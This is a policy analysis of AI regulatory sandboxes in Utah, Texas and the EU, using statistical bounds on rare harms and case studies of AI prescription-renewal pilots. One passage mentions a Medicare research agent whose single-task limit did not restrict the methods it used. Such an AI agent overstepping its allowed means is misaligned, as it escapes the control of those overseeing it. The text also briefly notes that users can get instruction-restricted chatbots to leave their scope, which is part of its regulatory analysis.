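The 3/n rule works only if somebody notices every serious harm, and the complaint records of Utah's legal services sandbox could not ensure that. If the regulator hears of only one harm in ten, the bound becomes ten times as high. A test of 10,000 uses with no reported serious harms would then be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 serious harms in 100 million uses.

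The uses also have to be independent. If 200 customers use an assistant 50 times each, the firm can report 10,000 uses, but a customer with unusual circumstances may get bad answers every time, while most customers never do. In the extreme case where harm depends entirely on who the customer is, the test provides only 200 independent observations. Even if no customer is harmed, the upper bound on the share of customers at risk is then 1.5%. Updating the model mid-test also reduces the evidence. If the supplier replaces the model after 7,000 of 10,000 uses without harm, the firm has only 3,000 observations of the version it will launch, and the upper bound on the rate of harm per use rises from 0.03% to 0.1%.

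Repeated use can also uncover errors that a single trial misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average score dropped to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the related prompts in a group. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

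The gap was much wider for some other models. Among the 12 models the paper compares, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, although all 12 succeeded on at least 98.5% of the groups when a single success was enough. A firm that demonstrates its product to a regulator by asking each question once, or by retrying until the answer is good, could make a very unreliable model look excellent. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates do not carry over to ordinary use, but the difference between one success and consistent success still matters for any product people use every day.

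The most serious problem arises when later uses differ from the tested ones. Suppose that all 10,000 uses in the letting agency's test concern rent and repairs, and that the assistant never causes serious harm on those subjects. On medical questions it causes serious harm once in 100 uses. After launch, tenants discover that it will talk about anything, and 10% of their questions are medical. The overall harm rate is then

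10% × 1% = 0.1%,

which is more than three times the bound from the test. (These numbers are also invented.) In 100 million uses, that is 100,000 serious harms, when the test seemed to rule out more than 30,000. A bigger test of the same kind would make matters worse. A million harmless questions about rent would lower the bound to 0.0003%, while the true rate stayed at 0.1%.

There are reasons to expect such a shift besides the skew from testing on volunteers. Fraudsters have much more reason to study a product with 10 million users than one with 1,000. Firms also add features, and an assistant that did well on typed questions could do considerably worse once tenants can send it photographs of their damp walls. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these mistakes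 than with text.

Payment apps also face new kinds of fraud after launch, but a firm can test each of an app's few functions separately and add up the risks. It cannot do this for everything people might ask a general-purpose assistant.

### Allen's case against AI sandboxes

Allen's objections concern what regulators learn from sandboxes, and they would apply even if every test were large and representative. In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2020), which is about the borders between states and countries, Allen predicted that countries competing for financial technology firms would loosen their sandboxes and stop sharing what they learned. The 2025 article extends the argument to AI.

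The firms in a sandbox are a skewed sample. Firms whose products already comply with the law do not need to join, and firms that claim to be outside its scope see no reason to, so regulators learn only about those in between. The firms that claim to be outside the law's scope matter more for general-purpose AI than for finance, because they may include the companies that supply the models.

Allen also argues that sandboxes encourage "cognitive capture", in which a regulator gets most of its information from an industry and gradually adopts the industry's outlook. The risk is greater when the technology is complicated and the regulator has publicly backed the firm. Doug Sarro's research on Canadian crypto sandboxes offers some support for this, as it found that regulators tended to act on risks only when they were familiar from traditional finance or after serious harm had drawn public attention.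 If that pattern holds for AI, regulators will be slowest to respond to the unfamiliar harms that a sandbox is supposed to reveal.

The third ground is that temporary relief tends to become permanent. When the Canadian firms' terms expired, they still could not comply with securities law. The regulators could have enforced the law, effectively closing the businesses, but they made the exemptions permanent. This evidence comes from one industry in one country, and crypto firms may have been unusually dependent on avoiding the rules. But a firm with many customers and employees is hard to close in any industry.

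Allen thinks regulators could learn much of what they need without relaxing any rules. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate on inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that regulators could resolve most questions that sandbox tests raise without live testing. Nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. Allen also cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening rules makes most sense in industries with little innovation, and AI is not short of investment or innovation.

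The article's claim that generative AI has little to offer is less convincing. Its examples include a Google model that recommended glue as a pizza ingredient and an OpenAI model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Models have since improved greatly. Kelly and colleagues cite a gold-medal performance at the university programming world finals and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Models still occasionally fail on easy questions, but these failures support Allen's caution about safety better than the doubts about usefulness.

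The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes at length, supports sandboxes, arguing that legislation is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and amending it would be difficult, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly. Ringe also expects a controlled test to identify risks before a product reaches the wider public. That is true of frequent harms, but by the 3/n rule a small test will miss many rare ones.

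### Restricting the product to one task

Supporters of AI sandboxes can reply that a firm can use a general-purpose model to build a product that does one thing, such as renewing prescriptions, which Utah has allowed a company to test. The regulator can then examine that task in the traditional way.

This reply is strong when the restriction is part of the software around the model. Consider an insurer that uses a general-purpose model to sort claims, and whose software accepts only two outputs, "pay" and "send to a person". The model might also write poetry or explain medicines, but no customer will ever see it do so. The worst error is a wrong payment, which the insurer can cap, or an unnecessary delay. It is also more reasonable to assume that later uses will resemble tested ones, because the system receives only claims.

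Restricting a chatbot's scope protects people less when the restriction is only an instruction. Telling a chatbot to discuss only rent usually works, but customers can sometimes get it to discuss other subjects, intentionally or not. The test therefore also needs to measure how often the restriction fails. Even if the chatbot answers none of 250 off-topic questions, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

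Limiting each product to one task also leaves some spillover in place. Twenty single-purpose products can share one faulty model, and a supplier can update the model that all of them use. For an agent, the important restriction is on what it can access. The Medicare agent's single task, researching medical spending, sounded harmless, but limiting the agent to that task did not restrict the methods it used.

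Restricting the product also has drawbacks for the firm and the regulator. Some products are useful because people can ask them anything, and a test of a restricted version would not show how the full product behaves.

### Supervising products that people already use

The other main reply is that people are already exposed to these models outside the sandbox. The tenant with damp walls can already ask a public chatbot all her questions, with no letting agency involved and nobody watching. If so, a sandbox test adds little risk, and it gives a regulator reports on what goes wrong and the power to intervene. Allen concedes something close to this in the draft of *Sandbox Boundaries*, arguing that the best case for sandboxes is that regulators can learn about technologies they will have to deal with anyway.

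The argument is good for advisory sandboxes, which add supervision without removing any rules. It is less clear for a waiver, because the test replaces one risk with another. Customers may lose a legal protection that still applies to the public chatbot, and they may trust the sandbox product more because a government agency chose it. To tell whether they are better off, someone would have to compare the product with what they would otherwise have used, and nobody had the data to do that in Utah's legal services sandbox.

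The reply also holds only if the right firms join. A company whose chatbot already reaches millions of people without a licence gains nothing from an exemption it does not think it needs. None of the leading model developers is in the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, for instance.

Governments can also require supervision without offering anything in exchange. According to Information Age, Australia's planned regulator could penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Companies like OpenAI would have these duties whether or not they had applied to a sandbox.

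## The Utah and Texas AI sandboxes

In 2024 Utah's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a "learning laboratory". The office studies how people in Utah use AI and recommends changes to state law. It can also sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which allows a company to use an AI product that a state rule would otherwise prohibit. The best-documented agreement allows a company's AI to renew prescriptions. Texas opened a sandbox in January 2026 under a law that sets fewer conditions than Utah's.

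### What Utah's law requires

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot relax a rule alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Every law that the agreement does not name stays in force.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, kept the five tests that a company must meet:

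- It has the technical expertise to run the product responsibly.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers substantial potential benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rule.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks.
- It has limited the scale, scope and duration of the test to suit the risks.

The amendments kept the 12-month limit on the first term but let the office extend it twice, by 12 months each time, so a test can now last up to three years. The 2024 act allowed only one extension. It also required each agreement to set limits on scope, "including" the number and types of users. Under the amended wording, those limits "may include" user numbers, so a cap on scale is now optional. The office's public guide, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, still lists the number of users among the things every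 agreement must spell out.

Lawmakers also repealed the section of the 2024 act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* (2026), that required companies to report incidents immediately. Each agreement must now set its own reporting deadline. In exchange, the office must audit every participant regularly. It can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and it reports to a legislative committee each November.

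The amendments added a weaker form of relief, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and an agency clarify how existing law applies to an AI product. Utah now has something close to an advisory sandbox in addition to its waivers. The whole act expires on 1 July 2027 unless lawmakers renew it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

### The agreement with Doctronic

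Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement that covers one task, renewing prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Deseret News (2026) reported the state's announcement on 6 January.

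The relief works much like a no-action letter from a single regulator. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or for breaches of certain telehealth rules, while the company keeps to the terms. Patients who are harmed can still sue. The division also promises not to discipline the doctor named on the prescriptions merely for relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance, in its answers to the public, that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

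The agreement lists 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company left out all injectable drugs for safety. The list does include blood thinners. The office later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. Both were on the list the state originally signed, although Doctronic had proposed including only drugs with established safety profiles and little potential for abuse.

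To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and whether the drug is working. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and tells the pharmacist that an AI issued the renewal. The system cannot change a dose or start a new drug.

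The system must pass a case to a doctor if the records show a different dose, if the answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines, or if something suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient needs an appointment with a clinician.

Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Its monthly reports cover approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the AI. It must also report any harm it learns of, and it cannot sell patients' data. A renewal costs $4, according to Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*, but the post is anonymous and therefore weak evidence. The agreement sets no price, though it bars charges for creating an account or checking identity.

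The agreement also has no insurance clause and no cap on the total number of patients. The office now tells the public that every participant must either insure itself against harm from AI or "self-insure", which means paying claims from its own funds. It states no minimum amount, so a start-up that self-insures may be unable to pay a large malpractice award.

### How many decisions doctors check

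Instead of a cap, the agreement has three phases of review. Doctors originally had to approve the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they would check every decision afterwards, and from then on 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

If 250 decisions contain no dangerous errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of such errors. At that rate, an AI handling 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 dangerous errors. If all 1,250 reviewed decisions contained none, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 240 a year.

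The original threshold had another weakness, because it counted all drugs together. Suppose that 3% of renewals are for blood thinners (an invented figure). Only about eight of the first 250 would be blood thinners, and eight clean cases cannot rule out an error rate of 31%:

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The office has since changed the threshold. Before a medication group can move to the second phase, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in that group and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions in the first phase, and the bound would be 1.2% for each class separately. This is a considerable improvement, though a class can still mix very different drugs. Aspirin is in the same class as the powerful blood thinner rivaroxaban, so the 250 clean cases might be mostly aspirin.

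The later phases protect patients less because a doctor who checks a renewal afterwards may find the mistake when the patient is already taking the drug. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 2,000 (both figures are invented). It would make five such errors a month, and a 10% sample would contain one every two months on average. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample too. If that is now the plan, it is much weaker than the full review in the signed agreement.

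Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, also provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI further. It does not require the company to freeze the system during a phase or restart the count of clean cases after a major update.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the office published results from the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

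A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Counting approval by either doctor, the share of appropriate renewals rises to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare. This procedure could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. If every renewal had needed approval from both doctors, the share could not have exceeded 91%.

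At these rates, if 10,000 patients asked for a renewal, the AI would issue 7,200 without prior review. A first doctor would have wanted more information in about 650 of those cases, and neither doctor would have supported the renewal in about 220. Most of these patients would probably be unharmed, since a missing blood test is usually not an emergency. But some drugs require the test because their dangers have no early symptoms.

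Fierce Healthcare describes the sample behind the results as small and gives no number of cases, so the 3/n bound applies only to the thresholds in the agreement, not to the results. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the doctor would both miss it and would agree with each other.

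The company's best-known figure, that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans 99.2% of the time, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Doctronic's founders are among the study's authors. The 91% figure is more relevant to renewals.

After about three months, the office reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thinks the pilot's safeguards make them unlikely to harm typical users. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

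After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The delay is mildly reassuring because it suggests the office does not advance companies automatically. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members are mostly doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect. It also argued that patients who renew without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

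The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They added that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

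The state's answer is good for the first phase, when a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but much weaker for the later phases, which were what the dispute was about. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, objected to letting an AI approve renewals independently and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that this is safe.

The best defence of the later phases is a comparison with ordinary practice. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that patients who run out of pills while waiting for an appointment can also come to harm. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the office considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew. But the pilot does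 not measure how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so it has the same gap as Utah's legal services sandbox.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom TechTarget quotes, also argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Her warning has some support in the company's plans. Its founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the system to approve more renewals and hoped to add injectable drugs once they had proved it safe.

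The board did gain some influence. The office now discusses proposals with a board working group, and new applicants will also need a review by outside evaluators.

### Utah's other agreements

The office signed an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers, in December 2024. The office's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased introduction in participating school districts, so the schools limit who can use it. A wellness app may drift into therapy, which requires a licence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company has 30 days to correct such conversations without a penalty, so the relief covers one way the app may exceed its intended scope. Because a correction within 30 days may come too late for a teenager in crisis, the agreement also requires the app to alert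 a trusted adult in severe cases.

The office has also approved a tool from the Utah company Dentacor that helps dentists interpret X-rays, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). In 2026 the office added several medical pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's goes further by diagnosing acne and starting treatment. The table compares both with Doctronic. The last row applies the 3/n rule to the first stage, assuming doctors find no dangerous error in it.

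| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew prescriptions | Renew psychiatric prescriptions | Diagnose and treat low-risk acne |
| Drugs | About 190 common drugs | Maintenance drugs, without antipsychotics or benzodiazepines | Creams and gels only |
| Doctors approve in advance | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Agreement rate needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95% |
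| Doctors check every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Upper bound after the first stage | 1.2% per group | 1.2% | 3% |

Legion's terms, which the office sets out in a comparison with Doctronic, are considerably stricter. Legion needs an agreement rate above 98%, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Doctronic would have failed that test with its 91% agreement rate, and with the 97% it reached after second reviews. Legion's AI must also stop and call a clinician if a patient shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

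Nolla's agreement limits the task in the software itself. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can only select from approved treatments, based on photographs of the face and structured medical data. It rejects or refers children, pregnant women and patients with severe acne. Even if the underlying model makes a strange mistake, the worst result should be an unsuitable cream, which is usually a minor problem, or a missed diagnosis, which could be serious if the spot is not acne.

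Accounts of Nolla's oversight are inconsistent. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one doctor approves each prescription in the first stage, but according to the office's answers to the public, two independent doctors must do so. The office also requires care pilots such as Nolla's to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then automatically loses its autonomy until doctors are again reviewing every case.

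The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also improves on Doctronic's terms by forbidding Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. But the clause that preserves patients' right to sue mentions only physical harm, whereas Doctronic's covers anyone harmed by the AI.

Two more pilots had not begun by early October 2026. In one, August AI will renew prescriptions, and in the other, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, have also signed contracts to test AI tools and report back.

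These agreements cannot suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed, questioned whether Nolla's tool is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has not signed the agreements, so the pilots depend partly on it choosing not to intervene.

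### Texas

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which came into force on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it with advice from a new AI council. An approved company can test an AI system without a licence, registration or other authorisation that state law would normally require.

The act does not list the laws that the department may waive. Instead, the department and any agency responsible for the field approve each test. Once a test is approved, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a waived law during it. Applicants must describe the system and its intended use, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how they would deal with harm, and prove that they comply with federal AI law. The act does not cap the number of users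 or require insurance.

The department cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. These forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material. The act also bans social scoring by government bodies and limits their use of biometric data to identify people. For companies, the prohibitions depend largely on intent, so an assistant that gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake does not violate them.

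A test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause, with no limit on extensions. Companies report quarterly on performance, user feedback and how they are reducing risks. The department reports annually to the legislature on the number of participants and their effects, and recommends changes to the law. The law firm Hooper Lundy counts Texas among the states with active sandboxes and expects disputes there like the one between Utah's medical board and the state's AI office. It is unclear whether Texas has admitted any company.

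### Limits on the task and limits on the firm

Neither statute limits a test to one task, and both leave officials to decide whether to set such a limit. Utah's definition of AI technology covers any product that uses AI. In Texas, a company could test a general assistant if the department and the relevant agencies agreed.

Utah's officials have used that discretion to draw narrow limits. Each agreement names one company, one product and a short list of activities, and the prescribing pilots add a list of drugs. The legal relief covers only the listed activities. Doctronic's general chatbot, for example, has no exemption, so state law applies in full if it gives dangerous advice about a drug that the company cannot renew. But the agreement does not limit the company's other AI services, so a patient can move from the renewal service to the chatbot on the same website.

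The narrow limits could also change without a vote. Under Doctronic's agreement, the director of the office can approve changes to the company's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The office has used this power to remove two drugs and raise the review threshold, and it could use it to add drugs or activities later.

In Texas, the guaranteed limits fall mainly on the firm, which must apply, report and renew its place. The act requires no description of the task beyond the applicant's own account of the system's "intended use". The department could make the sandbox as restrictive as Utah's by insisting on narrow uses. If it accepted "answering customers' questions" as an intended use, almost every channel of spillover would stay open for three years.

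## Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The main purpose of the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act is to help firms comply with the law before they put a product on sale. They therefore offer much less relief than Utah and Texas, which can waive a state rule for a company's test.

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and medical devices. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can get a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The sandboxes exist mainly for these providers, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), other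 AI systems can also enter and participation is voluntary.

### From the plan to the exit report

Under Article 57, a firm first agrees a sandbox plan with the national authority. It then develops, trains or tests its system for a limited time under supervision, either in a simulation or on real users. The Act sets no maximum length. The authority chooses a period that suits the project and can extend it.

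During the test, the authority advises the firm on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the authority finds a significant risk that cannot be adequately reduced, it can suspend the test or end the firm's participation, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024).

The firm receives an exit report describing what it did and what the test showed. Regulators and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments must take the report into account and use it to speed up their work "to a reasonable extent", but they can still conclude that the product fails.

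A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fine for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to third parties. Article 57 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*) extends the protection to fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped to supervise the test and gave guidance. If the letting agency in the earlier example tested its assistant in an EU sandbox, a data protection authority would probably take part, but the medicines regulator would not, so the protection would not cover fines under medicines law.

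The Act does not state clearly whether its own duties apply during a test. Ahern thinks the better reading is that they do, since the Act protects firms from fines but does not declare their conduct lawful. Consumer, equality, competition and data protection law also continue to apply, and the authorities that enforce them keep their powers. Where those laws leave them discretion, the AI Act requires them to use it to support innovation.

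The protection from fines is worth least to the small firms that the sandboxes favour. Most breaches by providers of high-risk systems carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million (an invented figure) therefore risks at most

3% × €2 million = €60,000,

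while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million. SMEs get priority access to the sandboxes. An order to take the product off the market would hurt most of them more than the fine, and the sandbox gives no protection against that.

### Two routes to a test on real people

A firm can test a high-risk system on the public without joining a sandbox, under Article 60. The table compares the two routes.

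| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any innovative AI system | High-risk systems |
| Approval | Authority agrees a plan | Authority approves a plan, and in some countries 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Maximum length | Set for each project | Six months, plus six more |
| Participants' consent | Authority and firm agree the safeguards | Compulsory, except in some police tests |
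| Cap on people or money | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| Protection from AI Act fines | Yes, in good faith | No equivalent |
| Liability for damage | Remains | Remains |

The plan for an Article 60 test must describe the population, place and period it covers, so the firm proposes the scale and the authority decides whether to accept it. Under the 30-day rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, as in Australia, an overloaded regulator may allow tests that nobody has examined. The firm must also register the test in an EU database, but police and border-control tests go into a non-public section.

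Most of the protection comes from participants' rights. The firm must explain the test and get each person's informed consent. Participants can refuse, or withdraw later without giving a reason, and ask the firm to delete their personal data. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm participants, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

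It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and recommendations. Under Article 61, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, the consent form must explain how to request this. For example, a job applicant whom an experimental system ranked last could ask the employer to ignore the ranking. The firm running the test must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the Act does not define appropriate protection. This rule gives no special protection to people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as debt.

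If a serious incident occurs, the firm must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. It normally has up to 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if someone has died. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*.

Unlike a scale cap, these rules protect each participant however large the test is. But they work best for systems that make decisions about people, because an institution can cancel a decision. If an assistant tells a mother what inhaler dose to give her son and she follows the advice, there may be nothing left to reverse. Only the mother took part in the test and consented to it.

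The rules also apply only if the system counts as high-risk, which depends largely on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it in the instructions and sales material. An assistant for questions about rent and repairs would probably not be high-risk, even if tenants also asked it about medicines. The letting agency could then put it on sale without a test plan, and its main duty under the Act would be to make clear to tenants that they were talking to an AI.

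### Reusing personal data

EU data protection law restricts what an organisation can do with data it collected for another purpose. Article 59 of the AI Act creates an exception inside sandboxes. For example, a firm in a sandbox might be able to develop a system that detects tumours using scans a hospital took to treat patients, without asking each patient again.

The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of the listed fields, such as health, climate, transport safety or public services. The firm must need personal data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not use it to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete it at the end. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

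Ahern describes the exception as very limited and thinks the burden of using it may deter firms. The exception is also a poor fit for developers of general-purpose models. A firm that wanted to train a chatbot on medical records would struggle to show that all the chatbot's uses served one of the listed interests. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so deleting the records may not remove everything it has learned from them.

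A separate amendment made in July 2026 also lets firms use sensitive data without a sandbox, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in their systems. This includes data such as people's ethnicity.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their national sandboxes. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

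A firm that enters a sandbox in August 2027 will have only four months to prepare for the first set of duties. It cannot be fined for breaching those duties before they apply, so the sandbox's protection from fines has no effect until then.

The Omnibus also widened testing outside sandboxes. Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. It now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow road, rail, aviation and machinery firms to test AI under national frameworks.

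Article 60a carries over most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, the time limit and protection for vulnerable people, but it omits the requirement that people can reverse or disregard the system's output. This makes practical sense, because nobody can undo a car's late braking. However, it removes the condition in the fields where a mistake is most likely to injure someone and where bystanders who never consented are most at risk. The frameworks must still ensure "a high level of protection" of health and safety, but national officials will decide what that requires.

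### The AI Office's sandbox

The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission originally planned to open the sandbox from 2028, according to a Council of the EU document, but the final text gives no date.

The sandbox would cover AI systems, not the models themselves. It would be open to a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It would also be open to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The main exceptions are AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

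OpenAI could therefore use the AI Office's sandbox for a chatbot built on its own model. An agency that builds an assistant for its tenants on the same model would have to use a national sandbox, even if the two products gave identical answers.

This division makes some sense. The AI Office would deal with a company that can change the model, explain how it trained the model and keep a version fixed during a test, whereas a firm that rents a model may not know when it changes. If a sandbox test revealed a fault in the model, the provider could also correct it for every firm that uses it. That would address the problem of many firms sharing one flawed model. However, no rule in the Omnibus requires a separate sandbox's findings to reach those firms.

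The entry rules fit this purpose badly. The AI Office must give priority to SMEs and to small mid-caps, which are firms that have just outgrown the SME definition, but few firms of that size develop both a general-purpose model and the product built on it. Those that do would benefit, as would small firms whose AI forms part of a large platform. The companies with the most widely used assistants would have the lowest priority. They also have the least reason to join, because their products are already on the market and Article 57 provides for testing before a system goes on sale. They could probably use the sandbox only for new systems.

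The Act sets no limit on the range of tasks that a general-purpose AI system may perform in a sandbox test, so the range would depend on the sandbox plan. The AI Office could accept "a general assistant for adults" or require testing one use at a time, much as the Texas sandbox could.

### What has run so far

Spain has gone furthest. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin. The organisers based 20% of each applicant's score on the degree of innovation or technical complexity. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, used the early experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. It also planned a report on best practice.

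These guidelines are useful because firms outside the sandbox can use them too, whereas the FCA's case officers mostly helped the firms they were assigned to. But the guidelines do not show how the 12 systems affected people, and there seem to be no published figures on incidents, complaints or the number of people involved. Spain's experience is therefore evidence that a regulator can learn from a small group of firms, but not yet that the sandbox's limits contain harm.

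Most other member states were far behind Spain. When Ahern reviewed their preparations in mid-2025, five were actively setting up a sandbox, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Including Spain, these figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. Luxembourg has said that its sandbox will offer firms an assurance of compliance, but the separate assessment bodies will still provide the "stamp".

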